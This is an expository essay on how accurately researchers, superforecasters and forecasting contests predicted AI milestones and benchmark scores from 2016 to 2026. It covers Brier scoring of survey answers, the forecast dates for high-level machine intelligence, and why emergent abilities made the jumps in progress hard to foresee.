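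Marcus claimed in July 2025 that recent progress had vindicated him, because systems such as o3 write and run programs while they work, and programs are the kind of explicit symbols he had always recommended. His claim has some merit, but the older tradition had expected people to build those symbols into the models by hand, whereas the models learned to write programs largely by predicting text. OpenAI also said that its system that reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that month used no tools.

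## How well did surveyed AI researchers date specific achievements?

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach 32 specific achievements. By early 2023 about as many had happened as the researchers expected, but the researchers were much worse at predicting which ones. When AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, researchers typically expected to wait years for several achievements that came within months, and for a few that programs had already managed. Unlike the NLP Community Metasurvey, these surveys asked for dates and probabilities, so graders can score the answers.

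### Thirty-two milestones

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The milestones in the survey included folding laundry, winning the World Series of Poker and writing a best-selling novel. Each respondent considered four randomly chosen milestones, so each milestone received only 24 to 52 answers.

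AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) defined a task as "feasible" if one of the best-funded laboratories could choose to do it and succeed in less than a year. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. For folding laundry, their median answers were 2, 5.5 and 10 years. The other half estimated the chance that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

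### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, scored the forecasts of the people who had answered in years. His method was roughly this:

1. He judged which milestones AI developers had publicly reached by February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. Since "feasible" allowed a laboratory up to a year to do the work, he compared this with the forecasts for the first five and a half years.
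2. He rounded each median forecast down to 90%, 50% or 10%, and rounded the least likely ones up to 10%. For example, respondents gave a program that writes good Python code a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10, so he counted this as 10%.
3. He calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the milestone was reached and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

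His results add up as follows:

| Probability after rounding | Milestones | Reached | Share reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The Brier score is therefore

(6 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.1²) / 32 ≈ 0.21

Overall, the researchers were neither obviously too cautious nor obviously too optimistic. Levermore estimated that their forecasts before rounding implied about nine successes, and he counted ten. They would have scored 0.27 if every forecast had been 1.5 times longer, and 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times shorter.

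The researchers were too cautious about language, however. Six milestones that they had given a 10% chance were reached, and these account for about 70% of the total error. Five involved language: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering two kinds of difficult question and explaining a program's moves in a game. The sixth was producing a video of a scene from a new angle. Four milestones that they had given a 50% chance had not been reached. Three were computer-game tasks and the fourth was folding laundry. Levermore also concluded that text generation and coding had progressed faster than the researchers expected, and games and robotics more slowly.

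The researchers scored well mostly because their forecasts implied the right total number of successes. A forecaster who gave all 32 milestones the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. Shuffling the researchers' forecasts among the milestones makes the score worse, so they did know something about which tasks were easier. Levermore's single shuffle scored 0.31, but the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. His rounding made the researchers' forecasts look somewhat less accurate than they were.

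The score also depends on some debatable judgements. Changing a milestone with a 10% forecast from "not reached" to "reached" raises the score by 0.025. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) counted the Atari milestone as reached in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark, but Levermore did not. The Python milestone, on the other hand, may not have been reached, because the question supposed that the program would get only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, whereas Codex had trained on public code, which contains many sorting programs.

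Zhang and colleagues were stricter overall, counting only two of the 2016 milestones, Atari and poker, as achieved by January 2022. The forecasts implied about four by then. By that count, the surveyed researchers had been slightly too optimistic, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

### The high-school essay

The most impressive 2016 forecast was of when AI could write an essay for a high-school history class that would get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. The median answers were 2 years for a 10% chance, 7 years (2023) for 50% and 15 years for 90%. Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), thought the 50% date was exactly right and praised the "panel of 352 experts" for it.

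But only 42 of the 352 respondents answered this question, and only about half of those gave their answers in years. The others gave a 25% chance within 10 years and 50% within 20, so their 50% date was 2036. Grace and colleagues combined the two sets and published a date of 2026. If AI reached the milestone in 2023, the answers given in years were exactly right, the published date was three years too late, and the other answers were thirteen years too late. In the 2022 survey, the median date was 2025.

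The graders also disagreed about when the essay milestone was met. Levermore judged in February 2023 that no program had met it yet. One high-school teacher had rated two history essays by ChatGPT below average, giving them 9 out of 20 or lower. Levermore later accepted that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used GPT-4, was good enough. Alexander dated the milestone to 2023. If a program could write such an essay in early 2023, the task may already have been "feasible" in 2022, because the definition allowed a year to develop the program.

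Counting the essay milestone as reached would raise the 2016 survey's Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24. Counting the Atari milestone as well would raise it to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question.

### The same questions in 2022

According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 738 people took part in the 2022 survey. Only about 45 of them had also answered in 2016. When Alexander scored their forecasts in June 2023, he found that AI had reached nine milestones, all before the median forecast date. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

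The fact that all nine milestones were early means little, because he scored the forecasts only a year after the survey. The earliest median date for any milestone was 2024, so any milestone reached by June 2023 would count as early. The number of milestones reached is better evidence. If respondents thought each of these eight had less than a 10% chance, they can't have expected close to eight within a year.

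Programs had reached three of the nine achievements before the survey, so the answers about them weren't really forecasts. The program Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median answer in 2022 for when AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker was 2027. Alexander dated AI's ability to group unfamiliar images and write Python to 2021, but respondents expected both in 2025. Some may have assumed they had misunderstood the question, since people don't expect a survey about the future to include things that have already happened.

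ChatGPT provides a fairer test, because OpenAI released it about three months after the survey closed. Alexander reports that his judges credited it with five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which respondents expected milestones barely correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the order in which they happened. Respondents expected the Angry Birds video game milestone to be reached first, as people had in 2016, but no program had yet beaten the best human players.

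Alexander scored the video and transcription milestones inconsistently. For the 2016 survey, he counted them as reached in 2021 and 2022, but for the 2022 survey, he listed both as not reached. Counting them as reached in both cases would have made the 2022 forecasts look even worse, because respondents expected both in 2027.

### Two wordings, 77 years apart

Grace and colleagues also asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years, by 2061. They asked other respondents about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. That forecast gave a 50% chance within 122 years, by 2138.

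These dates are hard to reconcile because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. AI Impacts points out that full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet respondents put it 77 years later. The conflict was even sharper among respondents who gave probabilities, with a median chance within 20 years of 10% for high-level machine intelligence and 0.01% for full automation.

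Other figures from the same survey differ because they were calculated differently. AI Impacts reports 40 and 90 years, a gap of only 50, because it took the plain medians of people who answered in years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, including those given as probabilities, and averaged the curves. Zhang and colleagues used a third method and got 2058 for high-level machine intelligence from the 2016 answers, which is close to 2061. The method can matter a great deal for individual milestones, though. For Atari games, the 2016 answers give a 50% date of about 2025 with the averaged curves and late 2033 with the method of Zhang and colleagues.

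The order of the questions may explain some of the gap. Before answering about full automation, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult jobs first may have led them to give later dates. Alexander suggests that many respondents, who worked on narrow problems such as computer vision, had never formed a view about human-level AI and made one up on the spot, so a small change in wording could have a large effect.

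Asking for a probability also tended to produce later dates than asking for a number of years. People who answered in years gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 40 years, while those asked for the probability within 40 years gave it 30%. Respondents with first degrees from Asian universities expected it in 30 years and those with first degrees from North American universities in 74, but seniority and number of citations made no clear difference. If the dates had rested mainly on expertise, the most experienced researchers would probably have stood out more.

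### Do forecasters always name the same distance?

The American writer Charles Platt observed that people always seem to expect human-level AI to be about 30 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar pattern, with forecasts clustering 15 to 25 years ahead, but notes that the evidence comes from a limited dataset.

Alexander tested this idea on the milestones. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast dates would have stayed the same if researchers had stuck to them, and would have moved six years later if researchers had always placed the milestones the same number of years away. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two. Some of this delay is reasonable, because forecasters who have waited six years for a laundry-folding robot should probably expect it later than they first did. The poker forecast is a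 clearer mistake, because it moved eight years later even though a program had already won.

The individual answers suggest that researchers favored round numbers of years more than one fixed distance. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median answers were exactly ten years, including those for writing simple Python code and for beating the fastest human runners with a two-legged robot. In 2022, half of the median dates were 2027, five years away. The typical distance had halved, so researchers had noticed that AI was progressing faster. But they still put poker and the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, in the same year.

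### The date for high-level machine intelligence

Later surveys allow a comparison over eight years. Each date in the table is the year by which respondents, taken together, gave the achievement a 50% chance of happening.

| When researchers answered | Number of researchers | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 (easier definition) | not comparable |
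| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2019 figure comes from Zhang and colleagues, who asked when machines would be better than the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is easier than doing every task. They also repeated the original question to people who had answered it in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the predicted date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people this could be chance.

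Respondents to the 2019 survey nevertheless gave earlier dates than those in 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones, although they now had to predict when someone would publicly achieve each one, not just when it would become feasible. The forecast for AI writing a best-selling novel, for instance, moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues thought this might reflect progress with transformers. Even so, some forecasts were too late. Respondents expected AI to succeed at Atari games in 2024, but DeepMind announced that Agent57 had done so about six months after most of them had answered.

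*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the October 2023 survey, for which AI Impacts recruited people from six publication venues instead of two. The journal version gives a forecast date for high-level machine intelligence 13 years earlier than in 2022. (Some accounts give the 2022 forecast as 2059, not 2060.) AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that almost all the questions were the same as before, so new wording can't explain the change. The added venues may have contributed, but the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys is a more obvious reason.

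AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, more than 18 months after the researchers answered it. It emailed 19,874 people and about 10% replied, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found people to survey.

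Forecasts put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away at the end of 2024, so they don't follow Platt's rule. The 2016 date was later than those in previous surveys, but this doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become more pessimistic. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had found a median between 2040 and 2050, but its question covered only machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person.

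GPT-2, GPT-3 and the first scaling laws appeared between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, but the date hardly moved. It then moved 13 years in the roughly 16 months that included ChatGPT's release. The researchers seem to have reacted to language models that everyone could use rather than to the earlier research that made those models possible.

### How much the 2016 score proves

Many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave such achievements a reasonable chance within a decade, which is good evidence that researchers did not think they were all distant. But of the four claims about foresight, this supports only a version of the date claim. None of the milestones required one system to write essays, answer questions and program, so someone who expected three separate programs could have given the same dates. Respondents also didn't have to say whether these abilities would come from predicting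 text or from larger models.

The score also depends on fewer independent events than the 32 milestones it covers. Alexander credits five of the milestones to ChatGPT alone. If OpenAI had released it a few months later, Levermore might have counted about five successes instead of ten, and the researchers would have looked too optimistic.

Levermore acknowledges that success over six years is little evidence of how accurate forecasts over forty years will be. *How Well Did Forecasters Predict 2025 AI Progress?*, by the research institute Epoch AI, found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did about as well in a survey about AI progress in 2025 as those who expected it later. We therefore can't use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term date to trust.

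Some of the worst forecasts from 2016 improved the score. Respondents didn't expect AI to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition until 2051, and Levermore gave them credit for thinking it unlikely by 2022. But in July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a similar contest for school students. Respondents to the 2022 survey had already moved the Putnam date up to 2027, which looks far more realistic. Levermore's method would have given both dates the same credit, because both were still in the future when he did the scoring.

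## How well did forecasting contests predict benchmark scores?

Forecasters who competed to predict benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022 badly underestimated how well language models would do at mathematics and exam questions. Later forecasts were closer. In a survey about the end of 2025, the median answers were about right on two of five benchmarks and close on two more. Forecasts of scores are easier to grade than forecasts of milestones such as writing a good school essay, because people are less likely to disagree about the outcome. But these contests included few questions about language models, and the answers to several of them often depended on the results of the same few models.

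### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, started his contest in August 2021. He asked what the best score of any AI system would be on 30 June in each of the next four years, on four benchmarks:

- MATH, a set of competition problems that his own research group had published, in which the system must produce the answer and not pick it from a list
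- MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level
- an adversarial version of CIFAR-10, in which small pictures have been altered slightly to fool the program
- Something Something v2, short videos of people handling objects, in which the program must recognise the action

The entrants used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Each question had $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four years, with more for later years. Entrants gave a probability for every range of scores, so Steinhardt could check how unlikely they had considered the actual score as well as how far off they were. A good forecaster should see results above their 95th percentile only one time in twenty.

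| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | somewhat lower |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | somewhat higher |

The MATH and MMLU results were both far out in the upper tails of the combined forecast. The video result was also higher than most entrants expected, but they had given it a reasonable probability. They overestimated only the result on the altered pictures, a benchmark that measures robustness, meaning how well a program copes with inputs designed to mislead it.

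The size of the error on MATH was partly luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from a language model called Minerva, on the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The MMLU result didn't depend on such close timing, because DeepMind's Chinchilla had set that record three months earlier.

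Hypermind's software may also have made the entrants look more confident than they were, since it limited how widely they could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that, without this limit, his 90% range for MMLU would have included the result. For MATH, he wrote that the result of 50.3% would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

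Steinhardt had another forecast that avoided this limit. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast, which means they had given only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be higher than that even in 2026.

Machine-learning researchers would probably have done even worse. When the contest began, Steinhardt was surprised that the entrants expected 52% on MATH by 2025, and he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what programs could do. This evidence is anecdotal, as Steinhardt acknowledged, because nobody had asked researchers to register forecasts in advance.

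A jump of this size had a precedent. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. A forecaster who knew this might still have expected about 13% on MATH, but should have given more probability to a much higher score.

### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023 scores on MATH and MMLU and published his reasons. The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was 86.4%, at the 66th, so neither should have surprised him much.

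Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who wants to take part, had nearly the same distributions as Steinhardt on the same day. They were slightly higher than his, and he judged them slightly better overall. Hypermind's entrants had a month longer and could read his published forecasts. They did better than he did on MATH, giving a narrower range that included the result, but on MMLU the result was again far outside their range. Their median for MMLU in July was 72.5%, and Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%.

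One participant skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. The contest therefore measured what outsiders could predict, and a few people connected with OpenAI already knew part of what surprised the outsiders.

Since Steinhardt had published his reasons, he could also check whether he had been right by accident. On MATH, he had listed several possible sources of improvement and thought it easy to imagine a total gain of 14 percentage points; the actual gain was about 18. Most of the improvements he listed happened, but he had forgotten that companies usually also train larger models on more text. On MMLU, he correctly expected the gain to come mainly from better general models rather than from work aimed at the test.

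His good result seems to contradict his earlier opinion that experts were even worse than the contest's entrants. Steinhardt explained that he had based that opinion on hallway conversations, whereas the experts now gave numbers in public and had a small amount of money at stake. He concluded that experts can forecast fairly well with some practice and the right incentives. But he also said that experts who bother to register a forecast might be more likely to be right than those who don't.

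*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. The evidence doesn't support this, because there is no proper set of researchers' forecasts for the first year. Steinhardt's own calibration may have improved, but two forecasts from one person can't show that researchers as a group improved.

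How accurate a forecast looks can also depend as much on the question's rules as on the forecast itself. Under the rules for MATH, systems could not use a calculator. About six weeks after the deadline, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. If the rules had allowed this and the result had come before the deadline, forecasts that looked well judged would have been much too low.

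### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The US-based Forecasting Research Institute held a much larger contest from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics and advanced AI, and also answered questions that could be checked sooner. By the institute's count, 80 were experts and 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy. (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a summary of the tournament, reverses these two numbers.) Only some of the experts specialised in AI.

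The participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side changed the other's views much in four months. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, thirty days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

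The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to what later happened in AI. QuALITY is a benchmark of questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
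| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) describes the three benchmark questions as forecasts for June 2025, but Steinhardt, who analysed the tournament while the questions were still open, gives the date as 2024. With either date, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

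An outcome with a probability of 25% should happen one time in four, so the experts' individual benchmark forecasts were not terrible. But all four results turned out higher or earlier than the experts had expected. If the outcomes had been independent, the experts' probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 500 chance of all four happening, and the superforecasters' about 1 in 32,000. These figures exaggerate the failure, because the outcomes were closely connected. A model that improves at mathematics and reading can raise all the scores at once.

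Forecasters did worst on the mathematical olympiad. As a yes-or-no forecast, the experts' 8.6% has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% has a score of 0.95, both far worse than answering 50%. Paul Christiano's 8% was about as far off as the experts' forecast.

The superforecasters had warning that they might underestimate progress. They initially gave a MATH score above 55% in 2024 only a 5% chance, though Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. By October they had raised their forecasts a great deal, and one participant cited the failure of Steinhardt's entrants as a reason not to underestimate progress again. The group still gave the eventual MATH result less than a 10% chance.

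This doesn't make the experts better forecasters in general. By mid-2025, the organisers could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including ones about weapons and energy. On these, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own field, and the small differences could easily have been due to chance. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public.

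The experts' forecasts for climate technology were worse than the superforecasters'. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and the actual 0.01 million. Experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI. Part of their advantage on AI could therefore come from a general tendency to expect progress in their own subject.

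The typical participant also failed to beat two very simple methods, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow changes. Assuming no change would have predicted MATH scores poorly, since one model had just raised the record by more than 40 points. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but the median still did not beat the trend method.

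The organisers will test the split between the two groups again in 2030, when they grade a question about whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Metaculus and progress that came too slowly

Forecasters on Metaculus also underestimated benchmark scores, but they overestimated several other measures of AI progress. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from the site in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) graded the forecasts on the 69 questions that had a clear answer by June 2023. These questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of research papers on certain subjects, and economic measures such as the value of technology companies.

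Overall, the forecasts were neither too high nor too low, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, as they had in the 2016 survey of milestones. Benchmark scores rose faster than the forecasters expected, while computing power and the number of papers grew more slowly. Economic measures were also slightly below the forecasts, but chance could explain the difference. When a forecast was too optimistic, the true value was often below the forecast's 10th percentile.

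The overestimates are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Some of the questions on computing power concerned a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations. A few of the top machines lacked the graphics processors that engineers use to train neural networks. Also, the number of papers published in six months depends partly on the timing of conference deadlines.

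Metaculus scores a numerical forecast by comparing the probability it gave to the true value with the probability that value would have if all values in the allowed range were equally likely. A score of zero means that the forecast did no better than this simple baseline. The average score was 0.70 on these AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all numerical questions on the site. About 30% of the AI forecasts scored below zero, even though forecasters could win prize money.

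Prieto found no sign that forecasts were less accurate when made further ahead, or more accurate on questions with more forecasters. But Metaculus had done better on an earlier, smaller set of AI questions, answered by some of its best forecasters and by AI safety experts. They averaged 1.77 on 11 numerical questions, with no bias in either direction. This group may have been better at forecasting, or the questions may have been easier.

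### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The best results for benchmarks come from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people gave forecasts for the end of 2025. The table shows their median forecasts and the results as Epoch AI graded them.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert baseline | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
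| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

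These forecasts were much better than those for June 2022, though most of the scores still rose a great deal in a year. Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. About 81% of these ranges contained the result for the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. About a third of respondents provided usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

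The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect because it combined forecasts that were too low with others that were too high. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and reported a score of about 24%, up from the previous record of 2%. According to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. Epoch AI found that the earlier forecasts were about 30 points too low and the later ones about 10 points too high.

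Some of the error on Cybench came from an outdated starting score. AI Digest told respondents that the best score was 35% and learned only later that a US government institute had measured 45%. The revenue question also relied on a figure for OpenAI that was several months old. But the companies' true combined revenue at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and even tripling it, the high end of respondents' typical growth estimates, would have given only $19.2 billion.

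Grading was sometimes difficult too. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after aren't strictly comparable. The RE-Bench result covers only five of its seven tasks. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high". Halfway through the year, AI Digest thought nobody could settle this question because OpenAI had replaced its rating system, but Epoch AI later counted the increase as having happened.

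The good results don't show that forecasters in general had improved since 2021, because different people took part. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. People who follow AI closely and expect rapid progress should do well in a year of rapid progress, but they might have done badly if progress had stalled.

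Some forecasts for the same year predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group whose members include Lifland, published "AI 2027", a detailed story in which companies automate AI research and may lose control of the result. In early 2026 the group graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, "AI 2027" predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. The self-assessment was fairly demanding, though the group had some freedom in choosing what to count.

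### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. Its results suggest that many experts still underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 that asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, almost five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

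This is a striking error, but the benchmark had only 15 questions, so each correct answer adds almost 7 points to the score. A forecast of 14% means about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem and had solved three between them. Compared with that combined total, GPT-5.2's improvement is smaller than its score suggests.

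The panel made a similar error in the spring. A model's "time horizon", as measured by the AI testing organisation METR, is how long a human expert would take to do the software tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. The record for 80% success was 1.5 hours when the panel began answering on 20 April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was already above the public's forecast and only about 20 minutes below the other two, with almost eight months of the year left.

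The experts' forecast implied that the time horizon would double about every seven months, a sensible assumption if one expects steady growth, but the next measurement alone doubled the record. The superforecasters, previously the more cautious group, expected a model to reach eight hours at 80% success in 2028, while the experts expected it in 2030.

### Which forecasters did best?

In 2023 Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself about equal at the top, followed by the AI experts in the persuasion tournament, the tournament's superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The ranking rests on little evidence. Only two results were available for June 2023, and both came from GPT-4 or a version of it trained further on mathematics. The tournament's questions were still open, so he compared its forecasts with newer Metaculus forecasts instead of actual results. The institute's later figures also put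 the experts ahead of the superforecasters, but they cover only four AI outcomes.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compares forecasts over a more recent 18-month period in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better. He also finds that his own forecasts from March 2025 were too slow, although critics had accused him of believing company hype. He thinks the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months generally took 6 to 18 months. That judgment is generous, because it means their timelines could be off by a factor of three.

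The type of question often mattered as much as the forecaster. Forecasters underestimated language models' scores in mathematics, exams and hacking, and the revenue of the companies that sell these models. They overestimated AI systems' resistance to misleading images, the growth of supercomputers and public concern about technology. Expecting faster change in everything connected with AI would have improved the first set of forecasts and worsened the second.

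Apart from the older Metaculus questions, the comparisons between groups use about a dozen measures of what language models can do, and these are not independent. Epoch AI notes that scores on its five benchmarks tend to rise together, possibly because they depend on the same underlying ability. MATH and MMLU also appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the persuasion tournament, so the same models beat both sets of forecasts. The contests are therefore good evidence that most forecasters underestimated language models after 2021, but much weaker evidence about which group would be more accurate if the pace of progress changed.

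## Why were the jumps hard to predict?

The best-supported explanation is that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, while its score on a particular task can stay near zero and then rise steeply. OpenAI's researchers could forecast GPT-3's loss quite well without knowing what GPT-3 could do. People also discovered some abilities only after a model was finished, and companies spent far more on training than the falling price of computing would have suggested. These factors help explain why forecasters underestimated language models, but fewer of them explain overestimates such as the 2016 survey's forecasts for computer games and laundry-folding robots.

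### Smooth loss and abrupt scores

Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. If mistakes are independent, as in LeCun's formula, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per step raised to the tenth power:

| Accuracy per step | Loss per step | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

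Someone who checks only the final answers sees little improvement while accuracy per step rises from 50% to 80%. When accuracy per step then rises to 95%, the share of correct final answers goes from 11% to 60%.

Before ChatGPT, Anthropic researchers described this kind of pattern in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022). Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter version got 8% and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The researchers compared this with the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day's weather. The loss is also an average, so it may not show a large change in one task.

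A rough calculation shows how much of the jump in addition comes from the scoring. If a sum counts as correct only when three independent digits are all correct, a score of 8% implies about 43% accuracy per digit, and a score of 80% implies about 93%. Accuracy per digit roughly doubled while the score rose tenfold. OpenAI also trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody saw how the score changed between those sizes.

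### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, the score stays close to what guessing would achieve and then rises well above it. Their examples include:

| Ability | Model that first showed it | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
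| Scoring above chance on MMLU, the collection of exam questions | Chinchilla | 70 billion |
| The same | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion |

The two MMLU rows show that the threshold can differ for the same task. Chinchilla was smaller than GPT-3 but was trained on much more text.

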